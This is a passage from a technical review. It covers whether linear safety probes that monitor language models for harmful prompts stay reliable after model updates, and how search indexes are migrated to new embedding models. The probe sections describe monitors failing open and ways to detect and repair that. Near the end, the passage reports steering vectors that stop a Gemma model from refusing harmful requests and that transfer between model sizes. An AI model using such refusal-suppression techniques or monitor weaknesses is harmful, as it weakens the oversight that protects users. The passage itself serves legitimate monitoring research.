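Duan found that fine-tuning lowered AUROC by at least 0.05 in nearly half of all cells. Shire and Kim found no drop that large in any of their 18 main results. This may partly be because Duan trained small adapters, while Shire and Kim used complete public releases. But Shire and Kim also did their own LoRA fine-tuning at the same rank as Duan (16), and it lowered AUROC by a median of only 0.009, compared with 0.037 for Duan's.

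The fragile probes for personal information don't explain the gap either. Duan's harmfulness probes used WildGuardMix, one of Shire and Kim's datasets, and lost at least 0.05 in 226 of 630 cells. Only 16 quantisation cells in the whole study lost that much, so at least 210 of the 226 must have come from the 420 fine-tuning cells for this task, a failure rate of at least 50%.

Token position is a more likely cause. Duan probed the vector at the last token of a chat-formatted prompt, where Laubrock found the largest changes after post-training. Shire and Kim averaged the vectors over all tokens of the prompt or the user's message, and Tsatsos averaged over the last eight. Averaging dilutes a change that affects only one position.

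Shire and Kim repeated the second phase with probes at the last position of the formatted prompt. The largest fall in AUROC grew from 0.004 to 0.048, just below Duan's cutoff. The thresholds also failed differently, with three monitors failing open and none failing closed. This comparison doesn't isolate token position, because they also reselected the layer and regularisation strength for the new probes.

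Regularisation penalises large weights when a probe is fitted. With few examples, thousands of coordinates and a weak penalty, a probe can give large weights to faint directions that happen to separate the training examples. An update may change these directions considerably without changing the model's behaviour much. Duan fitted each probe on at most 595 examples. Shire and Kim used 3,200 examples and a penalty at least 300 times as strong as their software's default. With the default penalty, their largest fall in AUROC at any layer was 0.157 instead of 0.106. But Tsatsos used the same default with at most 400 training prompts in each test on the original dataset, and those probes kept their ranking, so a weak penalty isn't enough to make a probe fail.

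Those larger falls also show that the result depends on the layer. Shire and Kim's main results are for the layer where the probe worked best before the update, while Duan's figures combine six fixed layers. But the choice of layer can explain only part of the gap, because in eight of ten first-phase results the largest fall at any layer was below 0.05.

Studies that used the same prompts also disagree. Duan's refusal-compliance probes and Tsatsos's probes both used XSTest, a set of 450 safe and unsafe requests with similar wording, and both were stable. Bakker and Louizos also used XSTest and fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on 256 or 512 examples of refusals, but their ordinary probes lost an average of 5.1 to 9.7 points of AUROC under LoRA, according to Shire and Kim. Shire and Kim consider the difference from their own results unexplained because no experiment separates the effects of model,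 data, task and amount of training. A stable AUROC in one study is therefore weak evidence that a monitor with a different token position, layer or fitting method will be stable.

### The probe that survived from Qwen2 to Qwen2.5

In one of Shire and Kim's tests, a frozen probe trained on Qwen2-7B-Instruct worked almost as well on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Its AUROC fell by 0.004 to 0.975, its false-positive rate rose by 3%, and it caught 70% of harmful prompts, down from 74%. This result seems to conflict with the measurements on separately trained models. Sweeney classed Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 as separate pretraining runs and found that their coordinates were almost unrelated at 1.5 billion parameters, which should make a frozen probe useless.

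Luck does not plausibly explain why a frozen probe works on an updated model. If the two models had unrelated coordinates, the old direction would have a cosine of about 1/√3,584, or 0.017, with the matching direction in the new model. Equal vector width is not enough for a probe to transfer either. Ordinary probes performed at chance when Bakker and Louizos moved them between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have the same width and number of layers.

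The probe's success therefore implies that the two 7B models share coordinates at least in the directions the probe depends on. The probe uses only one weighted sum of 3,584 coordinates, so its success doesn't imply that the models share all of them. The result also doesn't contradict Sweeney's measurements, which covered models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, because two generations of a model family may be related differently at different sizes. A successful probe can't show how the overlap arose.

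Two experiments would narrow down the explanation. Applying Sweeney's matching procedure to the 7B models would show how much of the coordinate system they share. Moving a frozen probe between the 1.5B models would show whether a probe can still work even where individual coordinates do not correspond.

Even the surviving probe's results depended on the position it read from. At the last position of the formatted prompt, the AUROC fell by 0.019 and the false-positive rate dropped to 24% of its old value. The two releases also have different default system text, which may have contributed to that drop.

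### Detecting a failed monitor without new labels

Some checks don't involve the updated model. Duan trained a predictor to estimate how much AUROC each probe would lose, using the type of update, the layer, and the probe's scores and vectors on the old model. For a family of updates left out of its training, the predicted and actual changes had a rank correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.58 for the best simple table of averages. This ranking can help a developer decide which monitors to test first, but it can't show that any of them still works.

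Other checks compare the vectors of the two versions without using the probe. In *The Geometric Canary*, Raju (2026) proposes a measure called Shesha. To compare a base model with its chat model, Raju computed the cosine distances between all pairs of prompts in each version and measured how well the two sets of distances agreed in rank. Across 23 pairs of models, the average change was 25.1% by Shesha and 12.9% by CKA. The two measures use different scales, so the larger number doesn't show that Shesha is more sensitive.

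Raju's false-alarm rates are more informative. In tests with artificial disturbances, a measure based on the Procrustes map raised an alarm in 44% of cases where accuracy had fallen by less than 1%, against 7.3% for both Shesha and CKA. But in the tests with added noise, Raju measured accuracy by fitting new classifiers to the altered vectors, so the damage there is lost information rather than the failure of an old probe. Like CKA, Shesha can't detect a pure rotation when it compares two versions this way.

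CKA also stayed high when probes failed in Shire and Kim's tests. Between the Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 base models, CKA was at least 0.993 at every layer, yet the probe's false-positive rate more than tripled. CKA measures overall geometry, so it can't show whether a small movement lies along the probe's direction.

A direct check needs only the benign prompts that the developer used to set the threshold. The developer runs them through the new model and counts how many now reach the threshold. This count is noisy. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% target, only about ten should reach the threshold, and chance alone typically changes that number by about three. Shire and Kim therefore also estimated the change from the mean and standard deviation of all the scores, assuming a normal distribution:

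G = [1 − Φ((T − μ₁) / σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((T − μ₀) / σ₀)]

Here T is the old threshold and Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. The numerator estimates the false-positive rate after the update, and the denominator estimates the rate before it. In the worked example, G is 6.4% divided by 1%, or 6.4. The check raises an alarm if G is at least 2 or at most 0.5.

The study compared several checks on 156 combinations of update and layer from the first phase. A monitor counted as damaged if its false-positive rate on other benign prompts had at least doubled or fallen by at least half.

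| Check | Damaged monitors detected | Undamaged monitors passed |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC fell by at least 0.05 or ended below 0.70 | 1.9% | 100% |
| Count of stored prompts at or above the threshold | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Estimate from mean and standard deviation (G) | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the whole distribution of scores before and after the update, so it also responds to changes far below the threshold, which explains its many false alarms. The simple count did about as well as the estimate, so a developer doesn't need to assume a normal distribution to find most failures. If the rate has changed, the developer can use the same stored prompts to set a new threshold.

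Testing with benign prompts alone misses some failures. If an update lowers the scores of harmful prompts but not benign ones, the monitor misses more attacks while its false-positive rate stays on target. To detect this, the developer also has to run labelled harmful prompts through the new model, but can reuse those labelled for the old version.

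## Tests of retrieval when the embedding model changes

A search index stores a vector for every document, and a new embedding model can make all of them useless at once. A frozen probe has the same problem on a smaller scale, because it stores only one direction.

### How an index ties documents to one model

The stored vectors are usually scaled to length 1. When a query arrives, the embedding model that made the stored vectors turns the query into a vector q, and the database returns the documents whose vectors have the highest cosine similarity to q, for example the top ten.

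Comparing q with every stored vector would be slow for a large collection, so most vector databases use approximate search. HNSW, a common method, builds a graph that links each vector to some of its near neighbours. A search starts from one vector, keeps moving to linked vectors that are closer to q, and stops when it finds nothing closer.

The graph's links join documents that the model placed close together, so they depend on the model, as the stored vectors do. Searching with queries from a new model therefore normally requires a new graph as well as new document vectors.

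### A half-migrated index

Suppose an index holds a million documents as vectors of 1,536 numbers, and its operator has re-encoded half of them with a new model that also encodes the queries. If the two models' coordinates are unrelated, the cosine between a query and an old vector is random, with mean zero and a standard deviation of 1/√1,536 ≈ 0.026, even when the old document answers the query perfectly. The highest cosine among the 500,000 old documents will be about 0.12, and the document that reaches it could be on any subject. A re-encoded document only loosely related to the query might score 0.3 and so outrank every old document.

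In this idealised case, re-encoded documents unrelated to the query would also score near zero. Real embeddings are less evenly spread because many models give all texts a large shared component. In *Granite Embedding Vision R2*, Awasthy, Florian and colleagues (2026) measured an average cosine of about 0.7 between the vectors of different texts for two compatible IBM models. With a new model of this kind, even an irrelevant re-encoded document scores around 0.7 while the old ones stay near zero, so every re-encoded document outranks every old one. A shared component in the old vectors doesn't prevent this, because it is also unrelated to the query and moves all the old scores by the same small amount.

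The database checks only the length of vectors, so it raises no error when the new model's vectors are as long as the old model's. Neo4j's *Migrate to a new embedding model* therefore warns users to re-encode even in this case.

A more careful system could encode each query with both models, search each half of the index with the matching encoding, and merge the two lists by score. Byun, Chang and Moon (2026) tested this in *PoTAS* on searches between images and text, and it failed when the two models' scores were on different scales. In two tests that replaced CLIP, an older image-and-text model, with models of 7 billion parameters, the best new score was higher than the best old score for every query, so the first result in the merged list always came from the migrated half.

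In that situation, the system can find the right item only if it is in the share t of the collection that has migrated, so recall is roughly t times the new model's. If the old model finds the right item 60% of the time and the new one 80%, the merged search matches the old model when t reaches 75%. This fits the main results of Byun and colleagues, where plain merging stayed below the old model on average until at least 70% of the collection had migrated. Text-to-text search was much easier. The two models' top scores were nearly the same, and results improved almost steadily during migration.

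Their remedy corrects a shift and a stretch in the scores, the same changes that make a frozen probe's threshold wrong. It rescales the new scores so that the highest scores in each part have the same mean and spread. The number of scores it uses from each part is proportional to that part's size, so at 10% migrated it uses the top two new scores and the top 18 old ones. Together with extra training for the query map, this kept average results above the old model's from the start of the migration.

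### Re-encoding beside the old index

The standard remedy avoids mixing vectors from the two models. The operator keeps the old index running, encodes every document again with the new model into a second index, checks the results, and then switches queries and index together. This gives the new model's full quality, but until the switch the operator has to store two sets of vectors and write new documents to both indexes.

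The time and money needed to re-encode a collection depend on what it contains. According to *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (2026), encoding 138 million documents takes more than 10 hours on eight H200 processors. The paper calls re-encoding prohibitive, but the commercial prices it lists, $0.02 and $0.13 per million tokens, don't support that for text at this scale. If the documents average 100 tokens, encoding the whole collection would cost about $280 or $1,800. Images take longer to encode. Awasthy and colleagues report 8 hours on one H200 for a million page images with their own fast model, and 16 to 107 hours with models that retrieve pages more accurately.

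Published savings from adapters are sensitive to the estimated computation for re-encoding. Vejendla reports that an adapter reduces the computation for an upgrade more than a hundredfold, based on an estimate of about 100 GPU-hours to re-encode and index a million short texts. Another table in the same paper gives a time of half an hour to one hour for re-encoding a million items.

Once the new vectors exist, parts of the old graph can be reused. *Standardized Tolerance for Adaptive Reuse and Repair* (2026) describes a method that compares the length of each link in the old and new spaces, keeps links whose relative length has changed little, and searches for new neighbours only around the rest. This speeds up building the index but doesn't reduce the number of documents to encode.

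### Adapters for new queries

An adapter leaves the stored vectors alone and changes the query. The new model encodes the query, a learned map g converts the result to the old coordinates, and the old index answers as before. Vejendla's Drift-Adapter learns g from a sample of documents that both models have encoded, by minimising the average of

‖g(f_new(d)) − f_old(d)‖²

where f_new(d) and f_old(d) are the two models' vectors for document d. Vejendla compared three kinds of map. One was a Procrustes map, one a linear map of low rank plus a constant, and one a small neural network that adds a correction to its input.

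The main test simulated an upgrade from MiniLM to MPNet, two public text embedding models, with 20,000 training pairs and databases of a million items. The score was the adapter's recall divided by the recall of a fully re-encoded index. Procrustes maps scored 95% to 97% and the neural network 98% to 99%. An upgrade between two sizes of CLIP gave scores of 94% to 98%. The maps added less than 10 microseconds per query, and 5,000 training pairs were enough for a score above 97%.

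The results were worse for less similar models. In one test, the old vectors were averages of GloVe vectors. GloVe is an older method that gives each word one fixed vector. The neural network recovered 71.5% and the Procrustes map 58.7%. A single adapter also did worse when different kinds of documents had changed in different ways. In an artificial test, one adapter scored 85%, while two adapters for separate groups of documents averaged 94%.

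The training objective limits what an adapter can achieve. If the adapter mapped every query exactly to the old model's vector for that query, the search would return the same results as the old system, so deploying the new model would not improve retrieval.

### The old model as the baseline

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When the Bill Falls*, argue that studies have compared adapters with the wrong baseline. A company can keep its old system instead of deploying an adapter, so the adapter is worth using only if it beats the old model, however close it comes to the new one.

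The tests covered 16 pairs of models and, for most pairs, used a million passages from MS MARCO, a collection of web passages with real search questions. Human judges had marked which passages answer which questions. The tests measured Recall@10, the share of a question's marked passages that appear in the top ten results.

Upgrading from MiniLM to bge-base, another public text embedding model, raises Recall@10 from 0.8335 to 0.8805. An adapter therefore has to reach 94.7% of the new model's recall (0.8335/0.8805) to match the old system. A Procrustes adapter fitted on 10,000 document pairs reached 46.8%. Zhao and colleagues then tried five families of adapter, each trained on document pairs, on query pairs and on both, and the best reached 64%.

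The table gives recall for six upgrades as a percentage of the new model's recall. The adapter columns show results from the best of the three training sets.

| Upgrade | Old model | Procrustes adapter | Best adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM to bge-base | 94.7 | 47 | 64 |
| MiniLM to e5-base | 94.8 | 6 | 64 |
| bge-small to bge-base | 98.3 | 78 | 78 |
| bge-base to Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 97.1 | 86 | 86 |
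| CodeSage small to base, on code | 99.9 | 99 | 99 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B to 8B | 95.4 | 96 | 96 |

The last pair is the only one of the 15 in which any adapter beat the old model, and the best margin was 0.0044. That is about a tenth of the upgrade's benefit and below the 0.005 that Zhao and colleagues had set in advance as the smallest difference worth counting. The CodeSage adapter came within about 1% of the new model, but CodeSage's two sizes are almost equally good, so search with the adapter was still slightly worse than with the old model.

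Measures of similarity between the two spaces helped predict how well an adapter would do. Across ten text pairs, linear CKA correlated at 0.75 with the recall of the Procrustes adapter. The relationship disappeared when Zhao and colleagues added the code pairs, so a CKA score can't replace a test on the collection itself.

### Why Drift-Adapter's figures are so much higher

For upgrades from MiniLM, Vejendla got 95% to 99%, while Zhao and colleagues got 47% to 64%. Part of the difference probably comes from the new models. The versions of MiniLM and MPNet that Vejendla used come from one library and had similar training, while bge-base, the new model in Zhao and colleagues' test, comes from a different developer. Zhao and colleagues also got 96% to 99% for the CodeSage and Qwen3 pairs. But a shared family isn't enough for results this high, because the best adapters for three pairs of bge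 models reached only 55% to 78%.

The queries also differed. Vejendla used held-out documents, so the adapter had to map the same kind of text it had learned from, while Zhao and colleagues used short questions. This difference can't explain the whole gap, because their adapters did poorly even when the training set included questions.

The most important difference is what counts as a correct result. Vejendla counts the ten documents that the new model itself places nearest to the query, whether or not they are relevant. This makes the new model perfect by definition and leaves the old model without a score, so a reader can't tell whether 97% is better or worse than no upgrade. By this measure, an adapter that imitates the old model's queries well can score highly only if the two models already rank documents almost alike. MiniLM and bge-base don't, since Zhao and colleagues found that 21.5%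 of bge-base's top ten lay outside even MiniLM's top 50. A perfect imitation of MiniLM's queries would therefore score at most 78.5% by Vejendla's measure.

Some details of Vejendla's experiment also need an explanation. New queries sent to the old index without an adapter reportedly scored 59% to 72%, although a search in unrelated coordinates should score close to zero. MiniLM's vectors have 384 numbers and MPNet's have 768, so the index couldn't compare them without some conversion. Two of the three text datasets, in their usual form, have only about 120,000 and 16,000 training texts, so a million-item database drawn from either must repeat texts. Repeats make a list of ten neighbours easier to match, because several can be copies of one text. Until someone reproduces the result on a collection without repeats, the figures of Zhao and colleagues are the safer guide for upgrades between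 text models.

### When an adapter does beat the old model

When the upgrade is larger, an adapter can beat the old model with a smaller share of the new model's score. *Multi-modal Knowledge Preserving Adapter for Embedding Backward Compatibility* (Byun, 2026) compared adapters with the old model on upgrades from CLIP to 7-billion-parameter models. On searches for document pages from a text query, CLIP scored 28.3 out of 100 and the new model scored 89.4, so an adapter needed only 32% of the new model's score to beat CLIP. Byun's adapter scored 45.4, which is well above CLIP but about half of what full re-encoding would give.

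That adapter is also trained to preserve the distances and angles between the new vectors while matching the old ones, so that it keeps some of what the new model has learned. It beat the old model on image-to-text and text-to-image searches in all three upgrades tested, while a plain adapter trained only to match the old vectors often did worse than the old model. In one upgrade, on a broad benchmark of 36 image-and-text datasets, the old model scored 40.3, the plain adapter 20.0 and Byun's adapter 49.6.

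### Converting the stored vectors

A converter works in the opposite direction, mapping every stored vector into the new model's coordinates so that new queries need no map. The operator has to convert the whole collection before searching it with the new model, but converting a vector with a small network is much faster than embedding the text again. Yoon and Arık (2025) estimate in *Embedding-Converter* that this reduces time and cost about a hundredfold.

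The converter is a four-layer network. Its training loss has three terms. One measures how far each converted vector is from the new model's vector, and the other two penalise changes in the distances between random pairs of texts and between close neighbours. The table shows the average nDCG@10, a score from 0 to 1 that gives more credit to relevant documents near the top of the list. The first test set has 13 collections that also supplied training texts, and the second has 12 that were not used in training.

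| Upgrade and test set | Old model | Converted vectors | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| gecko003 to gecko004, familiar texts | 0.507 | 0.536 | 0.561 |
| gecko003 to gecko004, unseen texts | 0.427 | 0.454 | 0.481 |
| OpenAI small to gecko004, familiar texts | 0.521 | 0.531 | 0.561 |
| OpenAI small to gecko004, unseen texts | 0.425 | 0.441 | 0.481 |

Conversion between the two Gecko models, which are successive versions from Google, achieved about half the benefit of re-encoding. Conversion from OpenAI's model to Google's, which also shortens the vectors from 1,536 numbers to 768, achieved about a quarter. In the OpenAI case, the converted vectors did better than the old model on average but worse on six of the 13 familiar collections.

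These results are better than those of most query adapters. The direction of the map may be one reason, because a converter learns to imitate the better model and the query keeps the new model's vector. Yoon and Arık also trained on far more text, up to 500,000 passages from each collection. But the model pairs and test collections differ, so the comparison is rough. Byun and colleagues compared the two methods directly on image and text search and found that their adapter did better than converters on average, even before any re-encoding.

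A converter also makes gradual migration simpler. The converted vectors are already in the new coordinates, so the operator can keep a single index and replace them one by one with vectors computed by the new model. No converter can restore details of a document that are missing from its old vector, so full quality still requires re-encoding.

### Re-scoring a window of old results

The old index can also supply candidates for the new model to rank. The old model encodes the query, and the old index returns the top results, for example 50. The system then uses the new model to encode any of these documents that lack a new vector, scores all 50 and returns the best ten. It stores the new vectors, and a background process gradually encodes the rest of the collection. Software for this, such as EmbedFlow, works with several common databases.

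The window of old results to be reordered has to be larger than the final list. Reordering only the old top ten leaves the same ten documents in the list, so Recall@10 doesn't change. For the upgrade from MiniLM to bge-base, Zhao and colleagues found that a window of 50 came within 0.0023 of the new model's recall. During a simple rebuild, recall is 0.0471 below the new model's, because the old model handles queries until the switch.

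To reach this quality, the system had to encode more documents early. By the time it had answered the test questions, it had encoded 26.4% of the collection, compared with 3% for the background process of a plain rebuild. An operator who wants to retire the old index must eventually encode every document, so window re-scoring changes when the encoding happens but not the total amount. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this follows from the requirement to finish the migration, not from an experiment. They did not study operators who choose to keep the old index permanently.

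The operator can calculate the early cost without running the new model. If each of m queries picked a window of K documents at random from a collection of N, the expected share of the collection in at least one window would be

1 − (1 − K/N)ᵐ

With 6,980 queries, windows of 50 and a million documents, the expected share of documents that need encoding is at most 29.5%, a limit that Zhao and colleagues proved for any pattern of independent queries. The measured shares were 25.4% to 26.5%, because popular documents appear in many windows but need encoding only once. The operator can get an exact figure by running past queries through the old index and counting the different documents it returns. In tests with windows of 25, the window met its quality target in seven of eight cases, and in those seven, predictions made this way were off by at most 4 documents in 100,000.

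The share of a collection that queries touch falls as the collection grows. On the full MS MARCO collection of 8.8 million passages, the same queries with windows of 50 touched about 3.8% of the passages. On a collection of 45,773 computer functions with 43,730 queries, windows of 25 touched all but 12 functions, so almost nothing could be postponed.

Predictions of quality were less reliable than predictions of cost. For the same upgrade, recall with a window of 50 fell by 0.0022 on a million passages and by 0.0078 on the full collection. On the full collection, the benefit of upgrading from MiniLM to bge-small was larger (0.055, up from 0.032), but the benefit of upgrading from bge-small to bge-base was smaller (0.010, down from 0.015). Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend measuring quality on the collection that will serve users. If the improvement is too small for the operator to notice,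 they advise a plain rebuild or no upgrade.

Users also wait longer at first. Encoding 50 documents took 31 to 187 milliseconds on one graphics card, depending on the model. It took up to two thirds of a second longer when a background batch was already running. An operator who can't accept that delay can use a smaller window, which loses more recall, or do a plain rebuild.

An adapter that is too weak to produce final search results may still be good enough to select candidates for re-scoring. For the two Qwen3 models, the old index returned results for adapted queries, and the new model re-scored them. This lost 0.0050 of recall, compared with 0.0016 for the ordinary window, but it needed slightly less early encoding and the old model no longer had to encode queries.

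### Training the new model to stay compatible

Developers who control the new model can prevent much of the problem during training. In 2020 Shen and colleagues introduced backward-compatible training for image recognition. They required the new model's vectors to work with both the old and new models' classifiers. This kept the new vectors close to the old coordinates, so new queries could search old vectors directly. Later work reduced the damage this constraint does to the new model, for example by giving it extra dimensions. In 2025 Jang and Lim extended the approach to models of images and text by first training an adapter and then fine-tuning the new model with LoRA.

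Making a new model compatible with the old one can still reduce quality, since the new model may need to improve on how the old one arranged documents. Vejendla objects that this approach makes model developers responsible for a deployment problem. Byun adds that it is impossible for customers who can use a model only through an online service, and that Jang and Lim's method did worse than simple adapters on large image-and-text models.

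IBM's Granite models are a recent case in which the constraint worked. Awasthy and colleagues extended a text embedding model with 311 million parameters to read page images, and wanted customers to keep their existing text indexes. During the first stage of training they added the loss

1 − cos(f_new(t), f_old(t))

for each text t, which grows as the text's new vector turns away from its old one. Later they trained only small LoRA adapters in the text encoder and finally mixed 10% of the old text weights back in. They did not test which of these steps mattered most.

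The average nDCG@10 over 25 text-retrieval tasks was:

| Queries from | Old model's index | New model's index |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 0.621 | 0.580 |
| New model | 0.598 | 0.592 |

Queries embedded with the new model retrieved slightly better results from the old model's index than from the new model's own. The two models' vectors for the same text had an average cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.93, and a text's nearest neighbour in the other model's space was almost always the same text. Fitting a Procrustes map between the two spaces didn't improve the match, so the two versions share a coordinate system as well as a geometry.

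By the standard of Zhao and colleagues, this is not an upgrade for text, because the old model with its own index still scores highest. The benefit is that one index can hold old text vectors and new image vectors. However, Awasthy and colleagues tested only text, so their results don't show whether scores for pages and texts are comparable enough to rank together, which was the difficulty in the merging experiments with CLIP.

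A developer can also design several models to share one space from the start. Voyage AI's *Text Embeddings* states that vectors from all models in its Voyage 4 series are compatible. MongoDB's *The Voyage 4 series now available* recommends encoding documents once with the largest model and encoding queries with a smaller, cheaper one. Operators can test such compatibility on their own collection by searching one model's index with another's queries, as IBM did. The shared space doesn't include Voyage 3, so customers who move from it still have to re-encode everything, according to Vercel's *Voyage 4*.

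## Tests of methods that carry probes and features to a new version

A query adapter converts a new model's vectors into old coordinates so that an old search index keeps working. Developers can convert vectors for an old probe in the same way, using unlabelled texts that they can run through both versions. If an update has only shifted the probe's scores, a new threshold is enough, and developers can set it with just a stored set of benign prompts. Another method describes every text by its angles to a shared set of reference texts. Training a new probe requires labelled examples.

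### Resetting the threshold

To reset a threshold, the developer runs the stored benign prompts through the new version, scores them with the old probe, and sets the threshold so that the target share of them score at or above it. The probe's weights stay the same. This works only if the developer has kept the prompts, not just their old scores.

Shire and Kim tried resetting the threshold on the nine results of their first phase, using 1,000 stored prompts and a target false-positive rate of 1%. The rate on other benign prompts averaged between 0.98% and 1.02%, compared with 15% for the worst frozen threshold. Those averages cover many random splits, and a single reset typically misses the target by about 0.3 percentage points. The stored prompts also have to resemble those that set the original threshold. Shire and Kim describe an anonymous submission in which resets missed their target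 when the benign prompts came from a different population.

A reset doesn't always restore the old detection rate. For the update from Mistral's base model to its chat model, the reset monitor caught 35.1% of harmful prompts, slightly below the 39.6% before the update. On the second dataset, detection fell from 71.3% to 62.6%. In the other seven results, detection stayed close to its old rate or improved.

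Resetting the threshold also cannot recover a signal that the old direction no longer picks up. In the earlier example with mean scores of 0 for benign prompts and 2 for harmful ones, suppose an update instead turns the harm signal away from the probe until the harmful mean is 0.5. The threshold of 2.33 still flags 1% of benign prompts, but the monitor now catches 3.4% of harmful prompts instead of 37%. Lowering the threshold would catch more of them but also raise more false alarms. Shire and Kim cite a simulation by Varshney in which choosing a new threshold recovered most of the accuracy lost to a shift in the scores, but less than half of the accuracy lost to a weaker signal.

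A developer without stored benign prompts might use live traffic instead. One method sets the new threshold to flag the same share of traffic as the old one did. When 1% of prompts were harmful both before and after the update, this method kept the false-positive rate within 10% of its target. When the harmful share rose to 5% between the two samples, the extra harmful prompts pushed the threshold up, and the monitor caught only 20% to 32% of them.

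Another method corrects the probe's inputs. Shire and Kim's probes first subtract each coordinate's mean and divide by its standard deviation, and the developer can re-estimate both on the new version. The original estimates came from equal numbers of harmful and benign prompts. New estimates from a balanced set gave false-positive rates of 1.0 to 1.7 times the target, but estimates from traffic with 1% harmful prompts gave 5 to 24 times the target. In the example above, the mean score is 1 over a balanced set and about 0 over benign traffic, so subtracting the traffic mean instead of the balanced mean leaves every score 1 too high. That alone raises the false-positive rate from 1% to about 9%.

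### Realignment

If the signal has moved to another direction, the developer can convert the new version's vectors back into old coordinates:

1. Run the same unlabelled texts through both versions and save the vectors at the probe's layer and token position.
2. Subtract each version's mean vector, m_new or m_old, and fit a matrix A that takes the new vectors as close as possible to the old ones.
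3. Convert each later vector h to ĥ = A(h − m_new) + m_old and apply the old probe to ĥ.

For a Procrustes map, A has to be a rotation. A ridge map allows any matrix but adds a penalty on large entries, so that it doesn't simply fit the noise in a small sample. The conversion adds no cost when the monitor runs, since

w·ĥ + b = (Aᵀw)·h + b′

where b′ collects the constants. The developer can therefore calculate new weights Aᵀw once and apply them directly to the new vectors. In the two-dimensional example with a 90-degree turn, the old weights (1, 0) become (0, 1).

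Duan tested realignment on 216 cells, fitting one map for each combination of model, update and layer. Of these, 105 needed no repair. For the other 111, Duan had prepared a series of repairs requiring increasing effort, from realignment through recalibrated scores and a few new labels to full retraining. Realignment was enough in all 111, which included 51 of the 54 cells for personal information, 27 for harmful requests, 24 for high-stakes situations and 9 for refusal-compliance.

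A repair counted as successful if it recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or brought the score above 0.70. This standard is lenient, since a probe that had fallen from 0.95 to 0.65 would pass at 0.71. But the two most damaged kinds of probe returned to about their original scores. Probes for personal information had lost 0.13 to 0.15 and recovered to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates. Harmfulness probes reached 0.954 to 0.958, compared with 0.951. As controls, Duan tried random rotations and maps fitted on mismatched pairs of texts. Both made the probes much worse, so the benefit came from the real correspondence between the versions.

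Duan's criterion uses only AUROC, so it doesn't test whether the old threshold still works. Shire and Kim tested the old threshold with Procrustes and ridge maps fitted on 1,000 stored benign prompts. Their 27 cases were nine from each phase and nine of their own LoRA fine-tunes. AUROC stayed acceptable in every case, but it had been acceptable without any repair. The false-positive rate was off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases with the ridge map and in 13 with the Procrustes map.

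The ridge map even damaged monitors that had been working. In the second phase, the false-positive rate at the frozen threshold had changed by less than a factor of 1.5 in six of the nine updates, but after the ridge map was applied, it was off target in all nine.

Shrinkage is a likely cause. Ridge regression pulls its predictions towards the average, especially when a large map is fitted on few texts, and this map had millions of entries fitted on 1,000 texts. Suppose the map shrinks every score to 0.8 times its old distance from the benign mean. The scores keep their order, so AUROC doesn't change. But the old threshold of 2.33 is now 2.91 standard deviations above the benign mean, and it flags 0.18% of benign prompts instead of 1%. Shrinkage would also explain why the Procrustes map did better, since a rotation can't shrink vectors. The choice of fitting texts matters too. When Shire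 and Kim fitted ridge maps on several thousand prompts, both harmful and benign, the result wasn't clearly worse than no repair in any of seven first-phase updates.

Realignment therefore restores a probe's ranking of prompts, while resetting the threshold corrects for a shift in its scores. A developer can do both by realigning the probe, scoring the stored benign prompts with it, and setting a new threshold based on those scores.

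Realignment doesn't always restore all of a probe's lost performance. Shire and Kim describe anonymous tests on OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3-4B in which realignment closed much of the gap between frozen and newly fitted probes. But in some cases the realigned probe still did worse than the new one, or worse than the frozen one.

### Linear maps between models of different sizes

A new generation may have a wider residual stream than the old one, in which case a rectangular matrix can map between them where a rotation cannot. Chen, Merullo and colleagues fitted affine maps in both directions between a smaller and a larger model from the same family in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025). They trained the maps to minimise the error of each, with a penalty if the two failed to undo each other.

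Let Ph + p convert the new model's vector h to the old model's coordinates, and let Sx + s convert an old vector x to the new coordinates. A probe reads from the stream, so its weights w become Pᵀw, as in realignment. A steering vector v is added to the stream, so it becomes Sv. The constant s plays no part, because a steering vector is the difference between two vectors and the constant cancels. A sparse autoencoder does both. With an encoder σ(Ex + b) and a decoder Df + c, the translated autoencoder has

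E′ = EP, b′ = Ep + b, D′ = SD, c′ = Sc + s

For a rotation, S equals Pᵀ, so probes and steering vectors change in the same way. For a stretch, they change differently. If the new model doubles every value on the first axis, a probe's first weight has to halve, while a steering vector's first entry has to double.

Chen and colleagues first tested the maps by model stitching, in which a map converts vectors from the early layers of one model into inputs for the later layers of another. Stitching GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium gave a loss of 3.08, compared with 3.07 for the small model alone and 2.77 for the medium one. The later layers of the larger model could use the converted vectors, but they couldn't supply information that the smaller model's vectors lacked. Stitching Gemma 2 2B to 9B gave a loss of 3.28, worse than the 2B model alone (2.52) or the 9B model alone (2.36).

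Averaged over eight classification tasks, a linear probe trained on Pythia-70m and applied to converted vectors from Pythia-160m was about as accurate as a probe trained on Pythia-160m.

Autoencoders lost more, with 21% to 42% of the variance left unexplained after translation between the two Gemma models. Part of this loss is unavoidable, because a dictionary from the smaller model's 2,304-dimensional stream can cover at most 2,304 of the larger model's 3,584 dimensions. But a translated autoencoder is a good starting point for further training. On Pythia, it reached about 90% explained variance with 30% to 50% less computation than training from scratch, even counting the computation used to fit the maps. For small dictionaries, fitting the maps took more computation than it saved.

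In GPT-2, translated features for sentence structure, such as the last comma in a list, kept their effect on the next token fairly consistently. Features for subject matter, such as animals, tended to transfer either very well or very badly. One feature that reduces an attention head's activity in the small model kept that effect in the medium model but also gained the opposite one, increasing attention.

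Steering vectors give the most direct test of causal effects. Chen and colleagues took vectors that make Gemma answer in another language and translated them from one model to another. For some languages, the translated vector worked almost as well as one computed in the target model, but for others it hardly worked. The vectors tended to work better for more frequent languages, and vectors for following formatting instructions had weaker results.

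Bello and colleagues had more success with refusal. They computed a steering vector from 128 ordinary requests and 128 harmful ones to stop a Gemma model from refusing. Vectors translated from the 2B to the 9B model, or the other way round, had about the same effect as vectors computed in the target model, although each average covered only 15 responses. Oddly, they add the map's constant to the translated vector, so part of what they insert into the target model is the same for every behaviour. They note that Oozeer and colleagues got mixed or negative results with affine maps.

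### Relative representations

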